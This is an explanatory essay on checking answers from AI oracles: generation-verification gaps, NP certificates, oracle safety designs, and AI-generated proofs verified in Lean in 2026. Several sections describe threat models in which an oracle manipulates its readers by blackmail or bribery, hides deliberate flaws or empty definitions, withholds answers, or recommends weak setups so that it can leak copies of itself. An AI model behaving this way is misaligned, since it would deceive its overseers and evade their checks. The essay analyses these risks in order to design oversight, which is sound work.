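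Reuse spreads mistakes as well. In *Extra, Extra*, the software engineer Bloch (2006) reported a bug in a search program that a well-known textbook had presented as proved correct and tested. The program added two positions in a list, and in a list of about a billion items the sum could be too large for the program to store. Bloch's own version, in the standard library of the Java programming language, had the same bug, which went unnoticed for years.

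A reusable answer is therefore worth checking more thoroughly than a single use would justify, because the checking time is spread over all its uses. If the experts spent 20,000 hours on the pension program instead of 2,000, that would still be only 72 seconds of checking per pension.

### Answers that arrive as a stream

Many useful answers apply only once. A diagnosis depends on one patient's symptoms, a forecast concerns one event, and a change to a program has to fit its current version. Checking yesterday's diagnosis does not show that today's is right, so the limit of H/c on safe use applies again. Romer points out that a design can be used in many places at once, while a person who can add can be in only one. The same is true of a doctor who can recognise a bad diagnosis, so the checkers' skill does not remove the limit.

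People can build a reusable tool to answer some of the questions in a stream. This works for pensions because the law defines the right amount, but nobody has written a complete definition of a correct diagnosis. A hospital that tested a diagnostic program on thousands of past patients would learn how often the program had been right, but not whether it is right about the next patient.

Tools would also have to handle nearly all the questions before experts could check the remaining answers. If tools handled 90% of the institute's 10,000 daily questions, 1,000 answers would remain each day for experts who can check 80. The tools would have to handle 99.2% to bring the remainder down to 80. Otherwise the institute must leave some answers unused or find enough low-stakes ones that it can correct after use.

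### When reading the answer is the danger

A person usually has to read an answer to check it, so a manipulative oracle may influence them before they finish checking. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suggest that an oracle might use blackmail, bribery or a pretence of kindness to get its users to release it. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may also phrase a prediction in a way that makes it come true. People who ask about future dangers instead want a warning that leads them to prevent the event.

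Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that the oracle would choose it if it could. One remedy, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if nobody will read what it writes. The other, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick from a list from which people have left out any answer that might be dangerous to read. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

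Safe messages can become dangerous when combined. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. The two halves could then form a harmful message that neither oracle could have sent alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer this way safe only if people can verify the first half before they ask for the second, so this design still depends on checking.

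The design also requires an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current answer, because otherwise it could spread a harmful message over many questions. A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *Oracle paper* objected that this amounts to assuming the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers choose the reward and can, in theory, make it end with each answer. His reply is right about the reward, but a trained system may not pursue exactly what its designers rewarded.

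This safeguard limits the oracle to choosing among options people have already thought of. It can pick which of 32 known compounds to test first, but it cannot describe a new one, write a proof or explain its choice. Its users may also struggle to judge the choice. For research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's pick alongside one chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. Users can then compare the two projects, but they must pay for both.

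A short answer can still be very dangerous to act on. A wrong "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe is only one bit, but it could kill thousands of people. Limiting the length of answers protects people while they read, but they must decide separately whether to act. They can skip the check before acting if the oracle chooses from a list of options that have all been checked already. If engineers have approved 32 bridge designs, the oracle's choice may waste money but should not endanger anyone. At ten hours per design, though, the engineers would spend 320 hours on checks before asking their question.

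### Sorting answers by the check they need

Where an answer fits more than one row of this table, the stricter requirement applies.

| Type of answer | Check needed before use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes or room bookings at one site | None, if staff watch the results and can go back to the old plan | The worst error costs less than a check |
| The same kind of answer for hundreds of sites | A trial at a few sites, and a full check if failure everywhere would be severe | One flaw could affect every site at once |
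| Depth of a building's foundations | Full check | The error may stay hidden until repair is very expensive |
| Approval of a drug, or repairs to a damaged bridge over an open road | Full check of correctness, purpose and safety | One error could kill people |
| Theorem or program for repeated use | Full check, more thorough than one use would justify | Every later use depends on it |
| Result from a checked program that people run themselves | Check that the input is correct and within the program's proven limits | The earlier check covers the calculation |
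| Diagnosis, forecast or code change | Full check if an error could do severe or lasting harm; otherwise correction after use | Each one is new, so earlier checks do not cover it |
| Choice from a list of options that people have already checked | None for safety | Even the worst option is acceptable |
| Long free-form answer from an oracle that may manipulate its readers | Restrict the possible answers before anyone reads one | A check after reading may come too late |

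## Choosing questions whose answers are cheaper to check than to find

An institute that must check every important answer can use more of them if it asks questions whose answers are quick to check. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit padlock may need 10,000 attempts to find it, but needs only one to test a code that a friend suggests. Writers on AI call this difference in effort the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is large, people can get far more from an oracle than they could find out for themselves, without having to trust it.

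Under this reply to the argument, the limit is still H/c, but the choice of questions is meant to make c small. Whether this works depends on how many questions have answers that are much easier to check than to find, and on whether those are the questions people need to ask.

### Problems with quick checks

Computer scientists make this idea precise with NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Can a van visit these 50 towns in under 1,000 miles?" is in NP, because anyone who has a suitable route can add up the distances. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists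 believe that some questions in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers take far longer to find than to check.

A certificate is evidence that makes an answer quick to confirm. The definition of NP guarantees one only when the answer is "yes". If the van has no route under 1,000 miles, the oracle may have no short certificate to give, and its users would have to trust its answer or search for themselves. The mathematical consultant Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that proving a problem has no solution is usually harder than proving it has one, although some problems do allow a certificate that no solution exists.

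Factorisation gives the simplest certificates. Suppose someone asks an oracle for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Finding the answer, 83 and 97, by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking it takes one multiplication. The difference grows very fast with the size of the number. According to Cook, if the two factors are primes of 1,000 digits each, checking them takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible.

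A certificate can also show that an answer is the best possible, even though that is a claim about every other answer. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 80 sheets of plywood. A table takes two hours and one sheet, and earns £40. A chair takes one hour and one sheet, and earns £30. The oracle recommends 20 tables and 60 chairs, which use up all the labour and plywood and earn £2,600. To show that no other plan earns more, it supplies prices of £10 for an hour of labour and £20 for a sheet of plywood.

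At those prices, a table uses £40 of labour and plywood and a chair uses £30. Neither product earns more than the value of what goes into it, so no plan can earn more than the value of all the workshop's labour and plywood. That value is 100 × £10 plus 80 × £20, or £2,600, which is what the oracle's plan earns. The owner can confirm this without knowing how the oracle chose the prices.

Problems like this, where the total and the limits are all simple sums, are called linear programmes, and mathematicians call the prices a dual solution. Every linear programme that has a best plan also has prices that prove the plan is best. With 10,000 products and 1,000 materials, an ordinary computer can do the check in about a second, using about ten million multiplications. Computers can also solve most linear programmes fairly quickly, so the certificate's main benefit here is that the owner doesn't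 have to trust whoever solved the problem.

### What a cheaper check is worth

The institute's experts have 800 hours a day for checking and would need 100 hours to find one answer unaided. The limits below assume that every answer passes its check.

| Time to check one answer | Most answers they can check in a day | Largest gain over finding answers unaided (g/c) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80 | 10 times |
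| 1 hour | 800 | 100 times |
| 6 minutes | 8,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1 minute | 48,000 | 6,000 times |

The oracle gives only 10,000 answers a day. Once a check takes less than about five minutes, the oracle's speed becomes the limit, and faster checks only free the experts for other work.

Quick checks also make an unreliable oracle useful. If each check takes six minutes, more than one answer in a thousand must pass for the oracle to save time, instead of more than one in ten. Cook likewise argues that current AI's errors matter less where people can easily catch them.

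A few slow checks can cancel most of this benefit. Suppose nine questions in ten have certificates that take six minutes to check, and the tenth takes ten hours to check. The average check then takes 1.09 hours, and the institute can use about 730 answers a day instead of 8,000. It would do better to set aside most of the questions without certificates, if they can go unanswered.

### Disagreement over how common the gap is

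AI alignment researchers disagree about how far the gap between the difficulty of finding answers and that of checking them extends beyond problems like these. Sceptics object that NP is a biased sample because it contains only questions whose answers are easy to check, so the gap there is not evidence of a gap for other questions.

An answer can be harder to check than to find. Suppose the question asks for a computer program that eventually stops running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word, but checking a proposed program can be impossible because no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

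The counterexample works because the request has many acceptable answers. If a question has one right answer, checking it never needs to take much longer than finding it, because an expert can work out the answer independently and compare the two. But writing a second program that stops doesn't tell the expert whether the oracle's program stops. Most requests for designs, plans and software also have many acceptable answers. Whoever produces the answer can use only methods they understand well, while the checker has to assess whatever methods the answer uses.

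Optimists reply that the user can reject an answer that is hard to check and ask for one that is easier. Someone who asked for a program that stops, and cannot tell whether the one they received does, can ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, someone who asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall does not need a precise instrument to judge a pile barely over six inches, because they can ask for a taller one. Optimists also point out that reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it.

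Sending answers back takes time, however. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to tell whether an answer can be checked in an hour, and only one answer in ten can. The institute then spends six hours on each answer it uses, five on sorting and one on checking. This reduces its largest possible gain from 100 to about 17.

The sceptics' main reply is that a hostile oracle would send a program that looks certain to stop but does not, and the user would have no reason to return it. They add that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. Hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

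Optimists answer that hardly anyone would then dare to write a paper either, and that people can delegate work as long as they have a reasonable chance of catching a bad result. This seems right for low-stakes work, where people can later correct errors they missed. But a reasonable chance is not enough when acting on a bad answer even once could do intolerable harm. The risk of being caught also deters an oracle only if it cares about the consequences.

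Another argument for optimism is that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but someone who finds one can prove it by breaking in. Programmers have held contests to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and optimists who have studied the entries report that even lay readers can quickly recognise the trick once shown it. If this holds generally, users could have other AI systems search for flaws and would only have to judge what those systems found.

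Sceptics answer that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none remain. They add that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they could not recognise even when shown, so the absence of known examples is weak evidence against such flaws. Optimists accept part of this but reply that if such flaws are common, there should also be many that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and people can look for those. The contest entries are only modest evidence either way, since human programmers wrote them and a superhuman system might hide its tricks better.

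The sceptics establish that no general law makes checking easier than finding, so an institute has to show that it is easier for each type of question it asks. The optimists establish that an institute can discard the answers it can't check, as long as it has enough that it can. Whether this is safe depends mainly on whether the checkers can recognise which answers they are able to judge. They lose only time on a false answer that leaves them uncertain, but they will accept one if they are wrongly confident that it is true.

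### Chairs, fridges and contracted code

The same disagreement arises over ordinary purchases. Most people can tell that a chair is comfortable, a bottle is watertight and a grinder grinds pepper, though they couldn't make any of these things. Optimists take this as evidence that people already rely on checking being much easier than finding, and that they are much better off than if they had to make everything themselves.

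Sceptics reply that buyers check only the properties that are easy to check. A person may find a chair and desk comfortable in the shop but develop a sore neck months later because the screen sits at a slightly awkward angle, and even then the cause is hard to identify. They also could not write down a test for which fridge would be best for them, given everything they value in the long run. If an AI supplied a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, they could not tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct.

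The fridge example shows how little complexity theory can settle about which answers are easier to check than to find. NP is a class of precisely stated problems, and "the best fridge for me" is not one until somebody states what "best" means. More computing power would not help, because the buyer has no test to run.

Contracted software falls between the two cases. Suppose a company pays a contractor to write part of an app and wants to know that the code does what it should and has no security holes. The company could in principle state its requirements in a formal language and have a computer check the code against them. But writing those requirements can take as much work as writing the code, and the company may not understand its own needs well enough to do it. If c includes the time spent writing the requirements, it can approach or exceed g. The company can spread that time over many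 versions of the code if it checks them all against the same requirements.

These cases show that people can benefit from goods they only partly check, but they are weaker evidence about an oracle that may be hostile. Chair makers seldom want to injure their customers, and a buyer can usually learn from people who have owned the same chair for years, which isn't possible with a new design from an oracle.

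### A hostile choice among passing answers

Even a perfect check covers only the property someone specified. If a thousand designs would pass and one has a hidden drawback, an honest oracle will probably return one of the other 999, but a hostile oracle can look for the flawed one. The check then sets only a minimum standard, and the hostile oracle chooses whichever passing answer best serves its own goals.

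One proposed remedy would remove most of that choice. Users give every possible answer a random number from 1 to m, and accept an answer only if it passes the check and has the number 1. To do this without listing the answers, they randomly pick a hash function, a short formula that calculates a number for any text. They give the oracle the formula and ask for an answer that meets both conditions.

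Suppose each answer is randomly assigned a number from 1 to m, and users accept only answers numbered 1. Let S be the number of answers that pass the ordinary check, and D the number of those that are dangerous. On average, S/m passing answers will be numbered 1, including D/m dangerous ones. If S is a trillion, D is 1,000 and m is a million, about a million passing answers remain, and the chance that even one of them is dangerous is at most D/m, or one in a thousand. Users can check the number themselves in an instant, while the oracle does most of the extra work because it has to search much harder.

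The method works only if dangerous answers are rare among those that pass. Its supporters argue that they must be, because an answer has to be very specific to steer events towards the oracle's own ends. If one passing answer in ten were dangerous, the same m would leave about 100,000 dangerous answers for the oracle to choose from. Even if users made m so large that only one answer remained, that answer would still have a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous.

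Critics doubt that dangerous answers are rare, because many harmful plans require only an omission. Suppose a laboratory asks for a plan to analyse tumour data on rented computers. Two database programs would work equally well, but one has a default password that users often forget to change. An oracle that aims to leak copies of itself could recommend that program every time and give accurate reasons for it. Experts who read the plan would find nothing wrong with any step. If half of all passing plans have an ordinary weakness like this, random numbers will not remove them.

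Supporters answer that people can defend against ordinary weaknesses by ordinary means. The laboratory could keep the oracle off internet-connected computers and carry out the plan on separate machines. On this view, the random numbers are a protection against the superhuman adversary, while security engineers handle accidents. This division seems reasonable for modest requests but less convincing for very ambitious ones, since a plan that uses extremely powerful technology may be dangerous in nearly every version.

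Users also have to choose m without knowing S or D. If m is too large, no acceptable answer exists and the oracle returns nothing, which tempts users to lower m and try again. A hostile oracle could withhold its answers until they do. In the example, lowering m from a million to 1,000 would leave about one dangerous answer on average. Users could compare several oracles to check whether one is withholding answers, but different oracles might follow the same strategy. Users should therefore fix m before they ask, and drop the question if the oracle returns nothing.

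Mathematical proofs largely avoid this problem. A user who wants to know only whether a theorem is true can have a computer check the proof and then delete it unread. A hostile oracle can still choose which valid proof to give, but the user learns only that the theorem is true, whichever proof it chooses.

### Whether the checkable questions matter

The safest questions may not be the ones whose answers people need. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a conversation in which one speaker proposes an AI that only answers questions. The other objects that its safety would depend on its builders' ability to give it that goal and no other, which is hard. The conversation ends with a system that handles only proofs from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that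 people might be able to build a system that safely tells them that a theorem has a proof, but that nobody can see how to use it "to save the world".

That is a very demanding standard. A system that does less could still be worth building, since proofs can establish properties of software as well as results in pure mathematics. But the criticism is partly right, because each restriction that makes answers easier to check also rules out some questions, which may include important ones.

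The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a less restricted system in *The NP genie*, a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Once people know where to look, the evidence must make the answer clear to every competent person, without their needing to trust the genie. His examples include the location of the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which experiments could reveal new physics with existing technology, and where to point a radio telescope to find alien life. None of these is a problem in pure mathematics, and several have answers that are much easier to check than to find. For example, a ship can inspect one stated position far more quickly than it can search an ocean.

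Aaronson adds that if the genie fails to produce evidence, people learn that no such evidence exists. This is true only if the genie always answers when it can. If an oracle may withhold answers, its users learn almost nothing when it doesn't give one.

Readers of Aaronson's post soon pointed out limits to the idea. Ernest Davis asked how anyone could confirm that an object was the Ark of the Covenant, which was on Aaronson's list. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz noted that the plans that would solve climate change differ from the plans people would expect to solve it. He suspected that a hostile oracle restricted to convincing answers would be far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia. Aaronson then asked anyone proposing a question to explain how people would verify the answer. An institute could adopt the same rule for its oracle.

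A wide gap makes each hour of checking more productive, but some important questions with a wide gap still take so long to check that people can check few answers. Suppose that one compound in a thousand cures a disease and that only a clinical trial can show which. Finding a cure by trial alone would take about a thousand trials on average, while checking the oracle's suggestion takes one, so g/c is about 1,000. But if each trial takes 100,000 expert hours, the institute's 100 experts can check only one suggestion every 125 working days.

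### An enzyme system with no known function

In a recent case from biology, AI produced a finding much faster than people could establish what it meant. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they identified 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for closer study.

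One agent found a long series of repeats in the DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes repeating units of about 200 DNA letters and a partner gene beside them. It also reports that the repeats are highly active while one such virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

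Some of the finding's claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the DNA sequence can quickly confirm that the repeats are there. It is harder to confirm that nobody had noticed them before. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen researcher challenged the finding, saying it matched work his group had already shown to Claude. A search of published papers could not have settled the matter, because it would have missed any work the group had not published.

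The enzyme system's function takes the most work to establish. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory work. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the preprint and called the link between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing". That is an expert's judgement that the question deserves study, but it doesn't answer the question. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still described the function as unknown in a version revised on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement.

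Five weeks is a short time in biology. In 1989 three groups found reverse transcriptases in bacteria, in systems called retrons. Biologists then took almost 30 years to learn that retrons help bacteria resist viruses. If each of the 20 candidates from the Claude search needed only a year of one team's work, a search that took less than a day would have created 20 years of work for that team.

Claude found a structure, but its function is a separate question that nobody has answered, so the case does not show that an answer took longer to check than to find. But anyone who wanted to use the system for gene editing would need to know its function. An institute that counted only the time needed to confirm the repeats would greatly underestimate c.

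Other questions in biology are much quicker to check. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins for 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs succeeded in testing overall, although the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. At a 20% success rate, a laboratory would test five designs on average for each success. These tests show only whether a design attaches to its target, not whether it would be a safe or effective drug.

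### Measuring the gap before relying on it

An institute can estimate g and c for a type of question before it uses any answers. It should first write down what an answer will be used for and what a passed check must therefore establish. Otherwise it may measure how long it takes to confirm the repeats even though it needs to know the function.

Suppose a hospital group wants the oracle to write staff rotas. The institute takes 20 past rota problems and asks experts to solve them without the oracle. The experts take an average of 40 hours per problem, so g is 40. This average should include time spent on failed attempts, because leaving it out would understate g. If the experts cannot solve the problems, g is unknown and the institute should rely on H/c alone.

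Other experts then check rotas from the oracle, without seeing its explanations, and record every hour they spend, including time spent preparing the test, writing down the requirements and settling disagreements. The institute should use the mean time per check, not the median. If nine checks take one hour each and the tenth takes 91, the median is one hour but the mean is ten, and the mean determines how many checks fit into a year. The institute should also record how long the experts wait for results, because a test that takes six months delays an answer even if it uses little of their time.

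If the checks take an average of two hours and 70% of the rotas pass, the estimated gain is 0.7 × 40/2, or 14. This figure doesn't account for flaws the checkers missed, so the institute should also test them with rotas that contain known flaws. Some of these should be ordinary mistakes, and others should come from skilled people who know exactly how the checkers work and have tried to get flaws past them.

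Suppose the checkers catch 18 of 20 ordinary mistakes but only 8 of 20 deliberate flaws, so they develop a more thorough check that takes eight hours and catches 19 of 20 new deliberate flaws. If 70% of the oracle's rotas still pass, the gain falls from 14 to 3.5. The institute should plan on the lower figure for any oracle it does not trust. The thorough check still missed one deliberate flaw in 20, and a superhuman oracle might hide flaws better than the people who planted these. That risk may be tolerable for rotas that a ward manager can correct the next morning, but not for answers where one mistake could kill someone.

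## Mathematics in 2026: a test of the limit

A computer can test every step of a mathematical proof, which is more than experts can do with a rota, so mathematics is where quick checks are most likely to remove the limit on safe use. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them, and became able to translate many of those proofs into a form that computers can check.

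Reading proofs was slow long before that. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed the proof in November 2026, 13 years after the announcement.

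### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must be either an axiom, which needs no proof, or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). The last statement is the theorem. Anyone can check such a list line by line without understanding what it is about.

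Lean, the language Claude used for the zlib proof, relies on a different system of logic but also checks proofs one step at a time. Authors may write a proof with large, complicated tools, including AI, but a small program called the kernel tests every step, so users have to trust the kernel but not the tools. A human referee who has read 500 pages may only skim the next 500, whereas the kernel applies the same rules to every step. A longer proof therefore needs more computing time but no more human attention.

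Authors can cite any result in Mathlib, a shared library that more than 700 people have helped write, instead of starting from the axioms each time. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

The kernel itself can have faults. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proofs at Imperial College London, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof pass. Users can protect themselves by running a proof through several independently written checkers. A false proof would then pass them all only if each had a fault that let it through.

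### Translating proofs with AI

People used to translate ordinary proofs into this form by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In autoformalisation, an AI reads the paper and writes the formal proof. As late as September 2025, people on one such project had to help the AI whenever it got stuck.

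The method improved quickly in 2026. In May, Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation worked. On 9 November, Anthropic said the same job now takes 30 hours.

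That is about nine times faster in two months. But these figures measure elapsed time and leave out how many agents worked at once, so the cost may have fallen by less.

A Lean proof of a theorem does not always confirm the written proof that comes with it, because an AI that has to produce a Lean proof of a given statement can succeed by changing the argument. In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company posted a paper and a Lean version together, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the paper and the Lean version do not contain the same proof.

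This doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true, but it matters to one who wants to reuse the paper's method, because the Lean check may not have tested the step they copy. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so an AI may still translate most papers well. The mismatches they found in real translations are more useful evidence of how common the problem is, though they are only examples and don't establish a rate.

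### From one proof to 722 papers

In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. At first, mathematicians could check it only by reading it. A complete Lean proof followed in late June and is publicly available in plby's *Erdos90*. By August other mathematicians had used the work in at least five further papers, listed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One of these papers shows that another well-known conjecture is false for the real numbers.

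The August announcement presented ten more results, each with a Lean proof. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computing, or $200 each. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the manuscripts' total length as 249 pages. A reader who trusted Lean's kernel could skip most of those pages and read only the formal statements of the theorems.

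On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed 160 hours to read one manuscript, the institute's 100 experts could read five a day and finish all 722 in 144 working days.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI also revised 14 others within a day.

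According to Buzzard's Xena post, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems, because the three papers shared one error and more than half of the collection had no Lean code. An error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without Lean code anyway. A better reason for confidence in Lean is that its kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

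Published counts of the Lean proofs differ, partly because they count different things. Buzzard says that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. He also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, and says that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Subtracting those leaves about 252, or 35% of 722. Quanta Magazine reports a similar share, "about a third", without explaining its count. On 30 November, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) put the share at just under half of all the results OpenAI had released during the year.

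One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more. It promised to add more Lean proofs, and warned in its notes on the collection that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Anyone using the collection should check what each Lean file proves and treat the remaining claims as unchecked.

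### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable version of the full proof, because one would have run to more than 250,000 pages.

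The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities used four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier for judging Lean code written by AI.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
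| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Yes. Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The third question guards against a common trick or mistake, in which a proof succeeds because someone has changed the statement or added an assumption. Contributors describe such proofs in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users. One recommends writing the target statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and the communities did this for the Riemann hypothesis. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not have worded the hypothesis to suit his proof, because Mathlib already contained it.

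Compiling a Lean proof is itself risky because the code can run other programs on the reader's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first isolated the code in case it deleted his files. His computer then ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A user who suspected the company or its AI should not rely on a check run on the company's machine. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and the final checks used an exported copy that could not run any programs.

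Some of the checking tools had the same origin as the proof. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Claude wrote con-leche, which served as both a proof checker and one of the two comparison tools. A check that used only con-leche would not have been independent. But Lean's own kernel, third-party checkers and the second comparison tool gave the same results, so a user can ignore con-leche and reach the same conclusion.

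In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the researcher Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, he does not know that such a result is true until he has studied it himself. Most people who accept the Riemann proof do rely on others in this way, but those others did not have to trust Claude, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

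A second claimed proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. Lean users settled the status of a far longer proof in a day because its author had supplied it in a form that computers could check.

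### Checking what a theorem says

The kernel can confirm a different theorem from the one someone meant to ask about. In Buzzard's example, someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but allows a, b and c to be any natural number. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author requires n to be at least 3 and also less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but empty, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. A Lean expert would see the problem at once in a two-line statement, but it would be much harder to find in a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. At the time of Buzzard's post, that statement relied on over 10,000 lines of code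 beyond Mathlib.

A similar difficulty affects one of the largest formal proofs so far. In November the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers, which suggests that the human checking Lean replaces was also incomplete.

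Independent experts told the magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's work. But the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a mistake left a group off the list, for example, the theorem would be false, so it would have no proof.

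This reasoning works less well against a deliberate error. A deceptive oracle could pass off an empty result by making one of the definitions too broad, so that the list included groups it should not. The theorem would then be easier to prove, and a proof would not be evidence that the list was the right one. An institute that does not trust its oracle therefore needs people to check the definitions.

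### Whether a result is new, and whether anyone understands it

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. His site had listed the problems as open because he had not known about those papers.

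People make the same mistake. *Formalization of Erdős problems* recounts how the mathematician Terence Tao solved one of the problems and proved the solution in Lean, unaware that Erdős had already solved it. Lean's kernel could not detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid. A repeated result is still true, so it is safe to use. Novelty matters mainly to people who award credit or pay for discoveries, and they still have to search the literature.

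Understanding takes much longer. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The conjecture has a Lean proof. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, compared the paper to something written by a person "on psychedelics". She had to ask an AI model to assemble one part of the argument from claims scattered throughout the text.

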